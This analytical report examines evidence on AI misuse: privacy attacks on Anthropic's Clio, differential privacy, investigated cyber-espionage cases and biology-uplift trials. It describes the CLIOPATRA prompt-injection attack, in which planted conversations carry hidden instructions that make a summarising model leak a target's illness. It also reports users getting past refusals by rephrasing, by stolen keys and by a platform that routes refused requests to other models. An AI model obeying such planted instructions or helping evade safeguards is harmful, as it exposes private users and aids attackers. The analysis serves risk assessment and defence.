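Usage within Anthropic shows the same trend. The company reports that from August to December, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Greater trust may therefore well have been justified, but we cannot determine from these figures whether staff were still watching closely and found less to correct, or had stopped checking as carefully. Automatic approval leaves the same uncertainty, because users who no longer approve each step can still watch and interrupt.

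The data have other weaknesses. Anthropic notes that the projects may have changed after the winter holidays, from hobbies to more narrowly defined work. The longest runs are also far from typical, and a long run is not necessarily dangerous, since an agent can spend 45 minutes tidying code or delete a database in a second. These times are also not directly comparable with the "time horizons" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person, whereas Anthropic measured how long the agent ran.

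Even so, the overhang means that a risk assessment from the day of release may be out of date a few months later if users can double an agent's independence without any change to the model. An assessor who assumes that a person will look at the agent's work every 20 minutes should keep checking that assumption after release.

In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, the average user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

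One of the three outside groups, a Stanford University laboratory, studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, however, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. The sample Anthropic provided left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the result may not hold for businesses, where a mistake can affect many more people.

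### Attacks on the privacy protections

All these studies rely on machines to read private conversations. Critics object that the method's privacy protections depend on language models following instructions, which they don't always do.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and attacked it. Their attacker knows a little about the target and wants to learn what illness they have. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. Hidden instructions in the planted text then cause the summarising model to include the target's details in the cluster's description. The planted conversations also push the cluster over the minimum size, so the minimum-size rule fails to protect the target.

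The researchers mixed 100 artificial medical conversations, one at a time, with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. Their attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. Guessing from those facts alone identified the right disease in 22% of cases. With Claude models running the system, the attack raised this to 34%, or 39% when the attacker used another language model to interpret the descriptions.

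A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description matched the target and named a disease, answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a version built with Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions. Success also fell as the sample grew. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the cautious attack worked on 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Anthropic's published analyses usually cover more conversations, but 2% is still a serious failure for a system meant to protect everyone's privacy.

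The grading model in Clio's final privacy check passed all 163 clusters from which the attack had extracted the disease, across the four model families. It gave more than half of them a perfect score, often on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness do not identify anyone. The disagreement is partly about what counts as private. But Anthropic's own privacy test used the same kind of grader, so its finding of no private information in the final descriptions is weaker evidence than it appears.

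Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio. It also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London for its 2026 pilot, and the auditors could not re-identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider outsiders who both plant conversations and read the published results. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, but I would not call the protections sound until auditors have tried it.

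### A stronger guarantee and what it costs

Differential privacy offers protection that does not depend on a model's judgement. Someone who sees the published results should learn almost the same things whether or not any particular conversation was in the data. Formally, a method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one conversation, and any set S of possible results:

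Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1, one conversation can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. This holds whatever the attacker already knows, and even if the attacker planted the rest of the data.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google. A model still extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation, according to *SHIP* (2026), which describes a later method. But Urania groups the conversations with a differentially private clustering algorithm, counts the keywords in each cluster, and adds random noise to the counts. It then describes each cluster from the keywords that remain frequent after the noise is added.

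The noise added for differential privacy hides rare misuse along with other rare content. In a simple version of the method, each conversation contributes one keyword, ε is 1 and δ is 1 in 100,000. The system must withhold any keyword whose noisy count is below about 12. A keyword from 500 conversations will almost certainly appear in the results. A keyword from only three conversations has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, and that chance is the same for a person's name and the name of a nerve agent.

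Researchers disagree somewhat about how much detail Urania loses in practice. Annamalai and colleagues, citing its developers' results, say that it performs substantially worse on several measures, including how many topics it covers, even with weak privacy settings. Google researchers who used it to study image generation in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) stress that evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a non-private system. Both can be true, since a summary of the most frequent keywords may read well but leave out less common topics.

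According to *SHIP*, most existing methods of this kind also release each attribute separately. They could report, for example, how many users are vulnerable and how many conversations reinforce delusions, but not how often the two occur together, which was one of the more useful findings of the disempowerment study.

The guarantee also has gaps of its own. Urania protects single conversations, so someone who discusses an illness in 20 of them gets much weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. And when Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania, they used ε values of 25 and 50, far too high for a meaningful formal guarantee. At 25 the noise still helped a good deal. With Claude models, the share of the attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%. At 50 it was 65%. (Kairouz is an author of both papers, so this was not an independent comparison.)

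A company can also limit what its system reveals. OpenAI's system, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. An attacker can extract much less without free-form descriptions. But fixed categories cannot reveal uses that nobody anticipated, and finding such uses was one of the main reasons for building Clio.

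For published statistics, differential privacy seems worth its drawbacks when a topic is common enough to be detected despite the added noise. It cannot replace the safety runs, which are meant to find particular accounts.

### What clusters leave out

A cluster shows what people asked for, but analysts can only guess why. A novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner can all ask how long a toxin takes to act, and a two-sentence summary may describe all three requests identically. Sharma and colleagues had to rely on a model's judgement of intent to exclude malicious users, so they probably missed some and removed some innocent users by mistake.

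Harm outside the conversation is missing too: Clio can count requests for phishing emails, but not the people who lost money to them.

Clustering also hides rare misuse. Three requests about poisoning someone are too few to form a cluster, so k-means puts them in the nearest large one, perhaps 500 conversations about household chemicals. The model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 500 summaries, which gives it about a 27% chance of seeing any of the three. Even if it sees one, it is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues therefore say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A model can instead rate each conversation for danger separately, as in the classifier check, but most of the alarms for a very rare crime will be false.

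People who disguise their requests are also harder to detect. The spam network was detectable because its accounts all asked for nearly the same thing. A more careful group could vary its requests, give each one an innocent explanation, and do part of the work with another company's model. Each request would then be placed in a different cluster, among the harmless requests it was written to resemble.

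## Investigated cases of misuse

Aggregate analysis can miss a careful attacker, but an investigator who follows one person for weeks may still work out what that person is doing. Published cases of cyberattacks are now detailed enough to compare with a threat model step by step.

### How a company builds a case

Investigations often start with a flag from a classifier, but they can also start with a tip from outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a pro-Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found it after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

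The investigator then looks at what else the account has done. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges. For example, one request to repair a log-in page is no sign of misuse, but fifty from an account that is also copying the websites of several banks are suspicious.

Evidence from outside the company can show that seemingly separate activity belongs to one operation. In one of Anthropic's cases, about 70 news sites looked independent but shared the same hosting, which led investigators to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. The sites had also published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Outside evidence matters because the company can't see what a user does with the model's output elsewhere. The user may also do part of the work with another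 company's model, as a Chinese influence operator did according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

Companies have to infer who is behind an account, and they state how confident they are in their conclusions. Three Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation, and public sources confirmed who some of them were. In another case, Anthropic had only low confidence that the people trying to recruit Uyghurs in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security rather than officers of it.

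The company then bans the accounts it can link to the actor, uses what it learned to improve its safeguards, and may share the findings with authorities, victims and other companies. Only some cases become public. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. Choosing cases this way is sensible for warning people, since defenders would learn very little from another ordinary phishing case, but it makes the report a poor guide to what most misuse looks like.

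*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of cases: 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it is not a random sample either. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. In the September report, by contrast, AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations.

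### GTG-1002 and the 80–90% figure

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it made public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for actors who abuse AI. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's news account, *Anthropic* (2025).

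The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so the model could run a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. Guru and colleagues report that the model worked through many stages of an attack this way, from scouting a target to choosing which data to take. They also report that the attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

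They also scored each of the 832 accounts from 0 to 100 by how much concern it deserved. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number. It stood out because its software let the model link those techniques without waiting for a person. A capability evaluation that tests each technique separately could easily miss this.

Anthropic's claim that AI performed 80–90% of the campaign drew the most attention and doubt. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* cited sceptics in the security field, including Dan Tentler.

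The percentage depends on what one counts. Suppose a model issues 990 commands and a person makes ten decisions. The model has performed 99% of the actions, but each of the person's decisions might have been necessary for the attack to succeed. If one counts hours of skilled work instead, the model's share could be far lower. Outsiders also can't recalculate the figure, because they lack the conversation records.

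The exact percentage matters little for a threat model. Even at 50%, the case would refute the assumption that serious attackers won't trust a model to act inside a victim's network. It also shows that the safeguards of the time did not stop these attackers. But the case provides little evidence about uplift, because a state-sponsored group can presumably hire skilled people and might have broken into the same networks with more staff and more time.

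### Two operations from the September 2026 report

Anthropic says the group it calls GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. AI agents helped research the targets, build and run phishing sites, and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operators mainly refined the agents' instructions and chose whom to attack.

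One part of the operation bears on the "remaining obstacles" link. When security companies learn to recognise malicious software, the attacker normally has to spend time and money replacing it. GTG-20006 had agents that checked whether security products recognised its software and rebuilt it if they did. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. The qualification matters because Anthropic doesn't report how often the rebuilt software succeeded or how long it lasted.

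In the second operation, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took whatever data they could get. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, that affiliate also copied log-in tokens from more than 40 companies' systems, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

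| Link in the threat model | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Chinese state-sponsored group | Group consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Loosely connected criminals |
| Intent | Espionage | Espionage, especially on Ukraine and drones | Theft and extortion |
| Access | Claude Code | Claude, including Claude Code | Claude, partly through keys stolen from customers |
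| The model's part | 80–90% of the campaign, by Anthropic's estimate | Building tools, phishing, parts of the intrusions, sorting data | Finding credentials, exploring networks, copying data |
| What people still did | The rest | Chose targets, refined instructions | Set goals, demanded payment |
| Known harm | Break-ins at government and infrastructure targets | Stolen mailboxes and drone technology, over 300,000 identity records | Over a terabyte from one victim, including millions of payment card records |

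The model's role in an attack is different from the uplift it provides. Anthropic says it judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But the report does not give the time similar attacks took the same people before they had AI. ShinyHunters was already known for several large thefts, so some of its success must reflect its own experience.

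The stolen keys also made it harder to tell who was using the model. The affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, during which the activity appeared to come from the victim. A company that counts malicious accounts might therefore count an innocent customer and miss the attacker. Identity checks on new customers would not have stopped the affiliates from using a stolen key.

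### Does the danger lie in the whole attack or in the exploit?

Much of the worry about AI and hacking is that models could find large numbers of new software flaws and write exploits (methods or code that take advantage of a flaw) for them. Anthropic accepts that this is a danger but argues that criminals' use of AI throughout an attack is a greater one, because it lets them work faster and attack more targets with fewer people.

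The cases support the argument fairly well. Most began with stolen passwords, exposed services, phishing or outdated systems, and Anthropic says none depended on an entirely new kind of technique. The ShinyHunters affiliates didn't need a sophisticated exploit because they could search more than a million apps for a key that someone had left behind. After breaking in, they used AI to understand unfamiliar systems and find the valuable data, which would otherwise take a person many hours.

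The same report also contains good evidence that exploit development matters. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in security and network products. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days", or flaws with no fix yet, in a month. A French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and used the exploit to break into at least four sites. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that Google had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI.

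Guru and colleagues found that, among 832 banned accounts, those that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. They treat this as a sign that the riskiest actors use the model inside a victim's network. But the score already includes the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. An actor who works inside a victim's network will tend to score higher on both, so the scoring method itself produces part of the difference.

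There is also reason to expect the balance to change. The attackers in the September cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the models Anthropic considers best at finding flaws. They might use a stronger model for different tasks. An assessor should treat Anthropic's claim as a good description of attacks in 2026 but a weaker basis for predicting the effects of the next model.

### When skill stops being a clue

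Anthropic says investigators can no longer infer an attacker's size and funding from the quality of an attack, because a criminal or an activist can now do with AI what only large, well-funded teams could do before. Custom tools and many simultaneous victims used to suggest such a team.

The activist in the WordPress case, GTG-50029, worked alone, targeting 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and gaining access to at least 14. The activist extracted about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, then built a search engine for looking up followers of a political movement by name. GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations, including foreign governments, and two of its operators were undergraduates.

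The undergraduates weren't complete novices, though, since they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic does not measure how skilled the activist was. These cases show that small groups can now run large operations, but it is harder to establish that people without skill can run them.

Independent evidence is consistent with the stronger claim. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available program that coordinates AI agents in an attack. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once.

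Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an actor's technical skill and the other parts of the risk score, which means that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. However, they studied only people whom Anthropic had caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The sample probably omits unskilled users who gave up early and skilled ones who avoided detection, which could make skill look less important than it is.

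Anthropic still attributed many of its cases using language, choice of targets, infrastructure, aliases and careless mistakes, all of which remain useful when a model writes the code. The problem is more serious for risk assessments that divide attackers into classes, such as lone novices and well-funded groups, and estimate how many attackers are in each class and how likely they are to succeed. If assessors classify past attackers by how sophisticated their attacks looked, they will count some individuals as organisations and underestimate how many individuals can carry out serious attacks.

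### New abilities or faster old methods?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and saw no sign that its models had given them new offensive abilities. Google's reports a year later describe much more automation but also say the methods are familiar.

In September 2026, Google's threat analysts said they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). But they described a suspected criminal who used agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours.

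Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports an automated pipeline for exploiting software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026), an attacker had left exposed a server running a system of AI agents. When a software maker released a security update, the agents worked out which flaw it fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it against websites that might not have installed the update. No person had to approve any of these steps. A note in the system's settings described it as a "pilot", and data from victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites.

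Readers can't infer much from the two months between the reports. Google found the system because its owner left a server open, so similar ones may have existed earlier on better-protected servers. A single case also doesn't show how many other attackers have done the same.

This autonomy is also limited. Google says the attack programs now in circulation exploit simple flaws and leave plenty of traces, which makes them easier to detect. AI-written exploits also often fail. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated attacks without human involvement within three to six months. Threat reports over the following months should show whether this forecast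 was right.

Speeding up a familiar attack can remove an obstacle altogether, even if defenders know how to handle the attack at its old speed. Suppose a company installs security updates ten days after their release, and attackers need 14 days to turn an update into an exploit. The company is safe from that exploit. If AI lets the attackers do it in one day, the company is exposed for nine days, even though the method is the same.

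Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. If AI were responsible for the increase, this would be the clearest sign of a new ability, but attackers may have found the flaws without AI, or defenders may have become better at noticing the exploits. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a German account of the report, gives an average of 11 a month for 2026, so August may also have been unusual.

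In the three companies' cases so far, people mostly used AI to apply old methods faster and on a larger scale, though there is some early evidence of AI-developed exploits. OpenAI's more reassuring conclusion dates from October 2025, before most of that evidence, so assessors should not use it to describe the situation in late 2026.

### What capability tests reveal before any case exists

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a cyber range that requires 32 steps to complete. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. It is closer to a real intrusion than separate puzzles are, because one failure can end the attempt.

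Suppose a model taking a 32-step test of this kind has the same chance of success at every step, the steps are independent, and it gets one try at each. With a 90% chance per step, it would complete all 32 in 3% of attempts. At 95% the figure is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. A fairly small improvement at each step can therefore take a model from almost always failing the test to usually completing it.

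An attacker can also help the model when it gets stuck. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would nearly always fail a 32-step test on its own, but it would need help only about three times. The attacker would then have a campaign that is 90% automated, close to what Anthropic claims for GTG-1002. A developer that looks only at runs the model completes on its own could badly underestimate how much it would help a person with some skill.

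Criminals who don't care whom they rob also have an advantage over a model in a test because they can choose easier targets. A test gives the model one network to attack, whereas the ShinyHunters affiliates could try thousands of organisations and concentrate on the weakest. If a model could break into just 1% of networks without help, it would still have ten victims for every thousand networks it tried.

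A range can also overstate the danger. Real networks may have staff who notice the intruder, disconnect machines and change passwords, and a simulation without such staff is easier to defeat.

Tests have the advantage that they can be run before any misuse occurs. When Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, it said its evaluations had already shown models' cyber abilities doubling in six months. The company had expected those abilities to keep developing, but it was still struck by how quickly attackers in this case had used them at scale.

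Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on the basis of tests alone. There was no record of public misuse because the public had never had the model. Guru and colleagues describe it as able to find and exploit flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic used a programme called Project Glasswing to study the model's offensive abilities and design safeguards before wider release. If Anthropic had waited for cases of misuse, the evidence would have come from people whose systems had already been attacked.

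### Why no cyber case involved Fable or Mythos

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most advanced models, in the cases it covers from December 2025 to August 2026. It cites safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain much of this, but there are other explanations, and several could be true at once.

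The simplest explanation is that few attackers had the chance to misuse the model. In June 2026, about six months into the nine-month period, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before making it available to the wider public. Investigations also take time, and those into misuse over the summer might not have been finished by September.

Attackers may also not have needed the strongest models. If Opus or Sonnet can search a stolen database, a criminal has little reason to pay more for a model with stricter safeguards. But at least one group, a Russian-speaking actor called GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. These attempts are good evidence that the group badly wanted better access, and the fact that they all failed shows that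 restrictions on access had some effect.

Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse. At least one prohibited user did reach its most advanced models, in a case described elsewhere in the report. The case concerned illicit distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another without permission. The user wanted to copy the model's abilities, so the case does not show that the cyber safeguards failed.

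To tell these explanations apart, an assessor would need to know how many people could use Fable and Mythos each month, how many harmful requests the safeguards blocked, and what share of test attacks the company's monitoring detected.

### Harms that frontier thresholds often omit

Many of the cases Anthropic describes fall outside the threat models most common in developers' safety policies. Five are biological, and the intent behind them is hard to judge. But many others involve surveillance, propaganda or conventional weapons, which may cause serious harm without crossing any of those policies' capability thresholds.

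In Mali, a person who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the operator's request, the component that writes reports on individual phone numbers does not require a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with other models, so the ban did not stop its use.

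This project mainly required ordinary software engineering, which developers want their models to do well, so no test of exotic abilities would have flagged it. The harm came from the purpose and the customer, which also makes such misuse difficult to prevent with safeguards based on refusals. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a report on people whom the authorities wanted to control, but the user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens. In an Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but often helped to build the surveillance tools.

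Influence operations provide better evidence of outcomes, because anyone can look up how many people read a post. Most of the content that Anthropic found attracted little or no real engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but investigators saw no sign that it reached beyond its own sites and accounts. Operations did better when they already had an audience, as Russian state broadcasters do. In these cases AI made propaganda easy to write, but the main obstacle was still getting people to read it.

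In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian operation in Latin America that it rated Category 5 on a six-point scale of influence, the highest rating it has given, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the operators ran a fake research centre and hired local people who apparently believed it was genuine. Those employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published. A risk assessment that measured only how persuasively a model writes would have missed much of how this operation worked.

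The weapons cases are harder to judge because Anthropic saw only part of each programme. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to help develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. This is rare direct evidence of where an attempt ran into difficulty, but it doesn't show how much Claude helped. The group had also already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

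Alongside the September report, Anthropic's researchers developed new tests of how well models can locate people from fragmentary information and engineer conventional weapons, such as drones that strike moving targets. The models made consistent progress on these tasks. Anthropic also introduced classifiers to detect and block work on powerful explosives and other weapons.

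## Biological research cases compared with evaluations and a trial

Developers designed their early safeguards against biological weapons to stop novices who want to recreate a known weapon but don't know how. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the reasoning. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, so even a small chance of an attack is worth taking seriously. Equipment and materials have also become cheaper and easier to get, so a lack of know-how is now a larger part of what stops people. Unlike a website, a good enough model can answer questions when an experiment goes wrong.

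When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. As a precaution, the company added classifiers that block a narrow class of information. Narrow classifiers interfere less with ordinary biology work, but they depend heavily on correctly identifying who is asking and why.

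### What the evaluations measured

Developers tested for this danger largely with written questions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the practices of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already passed expert level on most of the public question sets. On the hardest, a virology troubleshooting test, specialists with internet access scored 22.1% on average in their own fields. Within a year, Claude went from below the experts' level to well above it.

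Ho and Berg argue that these scores are much more informative when they are low. A model that fails a virology test probably can't help a novice much, but one that passes might help a great deal or hardly at all, because the questions leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult.

Anthropic's planning trials were closer to the threat model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude 4 models scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures. But Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out.

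The published description of one such trial also left Ho and Berg unsure what the scores meant. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score. Taken literally, this threshold required the group with Claude to score 125%. The scale might go above 100%, but Anthropic didn't say whether it does. It is reasonable to withhold some details that could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how knowing the range of a scale would help one.

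Sceptics of the whole threat model object that laboratory work requires physical skills that people learn by practice, and that building a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory. Written tests can't answer either objection. Ho and Berg suspect that the objection about physical skills is somewhat overstated. They thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified because the evaluations had made the danger plausible, even though they provided no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to build a weapon. Settling the matter would require at least experiments with people in real laboratories.

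Anthropic ran a small trial in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures. The trial found no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, so the model had little room to improve the results.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

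The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the much lower rate they observed, a trial of this size had only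 about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI help were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect is probably positive and modest, but there may be no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the result as a starting point for further trials.

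Other results also suggest some benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. A higher share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Partial progress matters in a threat model because a determined attacker may have much longer than eight weeks.

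The conversations help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but for the DNA assembly task they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, which a specialist might have noticed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

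Ho and Berg had warned that such trials could err in either direction, and this one has weaknesses of both kinds. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the participants were mostly paid undergraduates with four hours of training in using the models, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

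A lack of laboratory skill therefore still seems to have been a serious obstacle for novices using mid-2025 models. The people in the cases Anthropic published seven months later had already mostly overcome it.

### Five cases with working scientists

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. It believes no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant to cause harm.

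| Research | User | Route to Claude | Model | Classifier's response | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists, for work at a military institute | Platform that hid its users' location | Not named | Blocked the grant request | Later edited research documents |
| Avian influenza | Researcher with a credible institution | Rented US server | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work on weak models, according to Anthropic | Data analysis and study design |
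| Orthopoxviruses | Applicant at a state-associated laboratory | Reseller with over a dozen customers | Opus 5 | Did not block | Drafted a full grant application |
| Venom toxins | Researcher in a state-supported programme | Account in an unsupported region | Not named | Mostly did not intervene | Helped build a catalogue and design software |
| Other toxins | Researcher in a national programme | Account in an unsupported region | Not named | Mostly did not intervene | Computational redesign, progress reports |

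The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic investigated because the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero data retention service to hide what the scientists were asking.

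The platform's developer knew that Claude's refusals annoyed these customers and built a system that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days with a new version designed to send sensitive biology questions straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

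Anthropic could see this displacement only because the people moving requests elsewhere used Claude to do the programming. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered. The block reduced what Claude contributed to the proposal, but outsiders cannot tell how much it reduced the help the researchers received.

In the influenza case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes the use of weak models to its classifiers, which block such work on stronger ones. It describes the uplift as limited and the help as primarily clerical, although Claude also offered ideas for studies and their design, which many scientists would not call clerical. Anthropic based its estimate of the uplift on the conversations and its knowledge of the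 two models. The estimate may well be right, but as in the cyber cases, Anthropic had no comparison with the same person working without Claude.

The case involving orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, involved a much stronger model, Opus 5. A reseller's customer used it to draft a complete application, from the hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. Gounder summarises the proposal as altering viruses to better evade immune defences, but in Anthropic's account the experiments would have weakened the virus to learn what a particular gene does. The findings could be useful for either purpose.

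An hour is very fast for a grant application, but the application is a small part of the research. If a three-year project includes two months of writing the application, cutting that to an hour shortens the project by less than 6%. The benefit could be larger if the model's ideas were also better than the applicant's, but Anthropic does not report measuring this.

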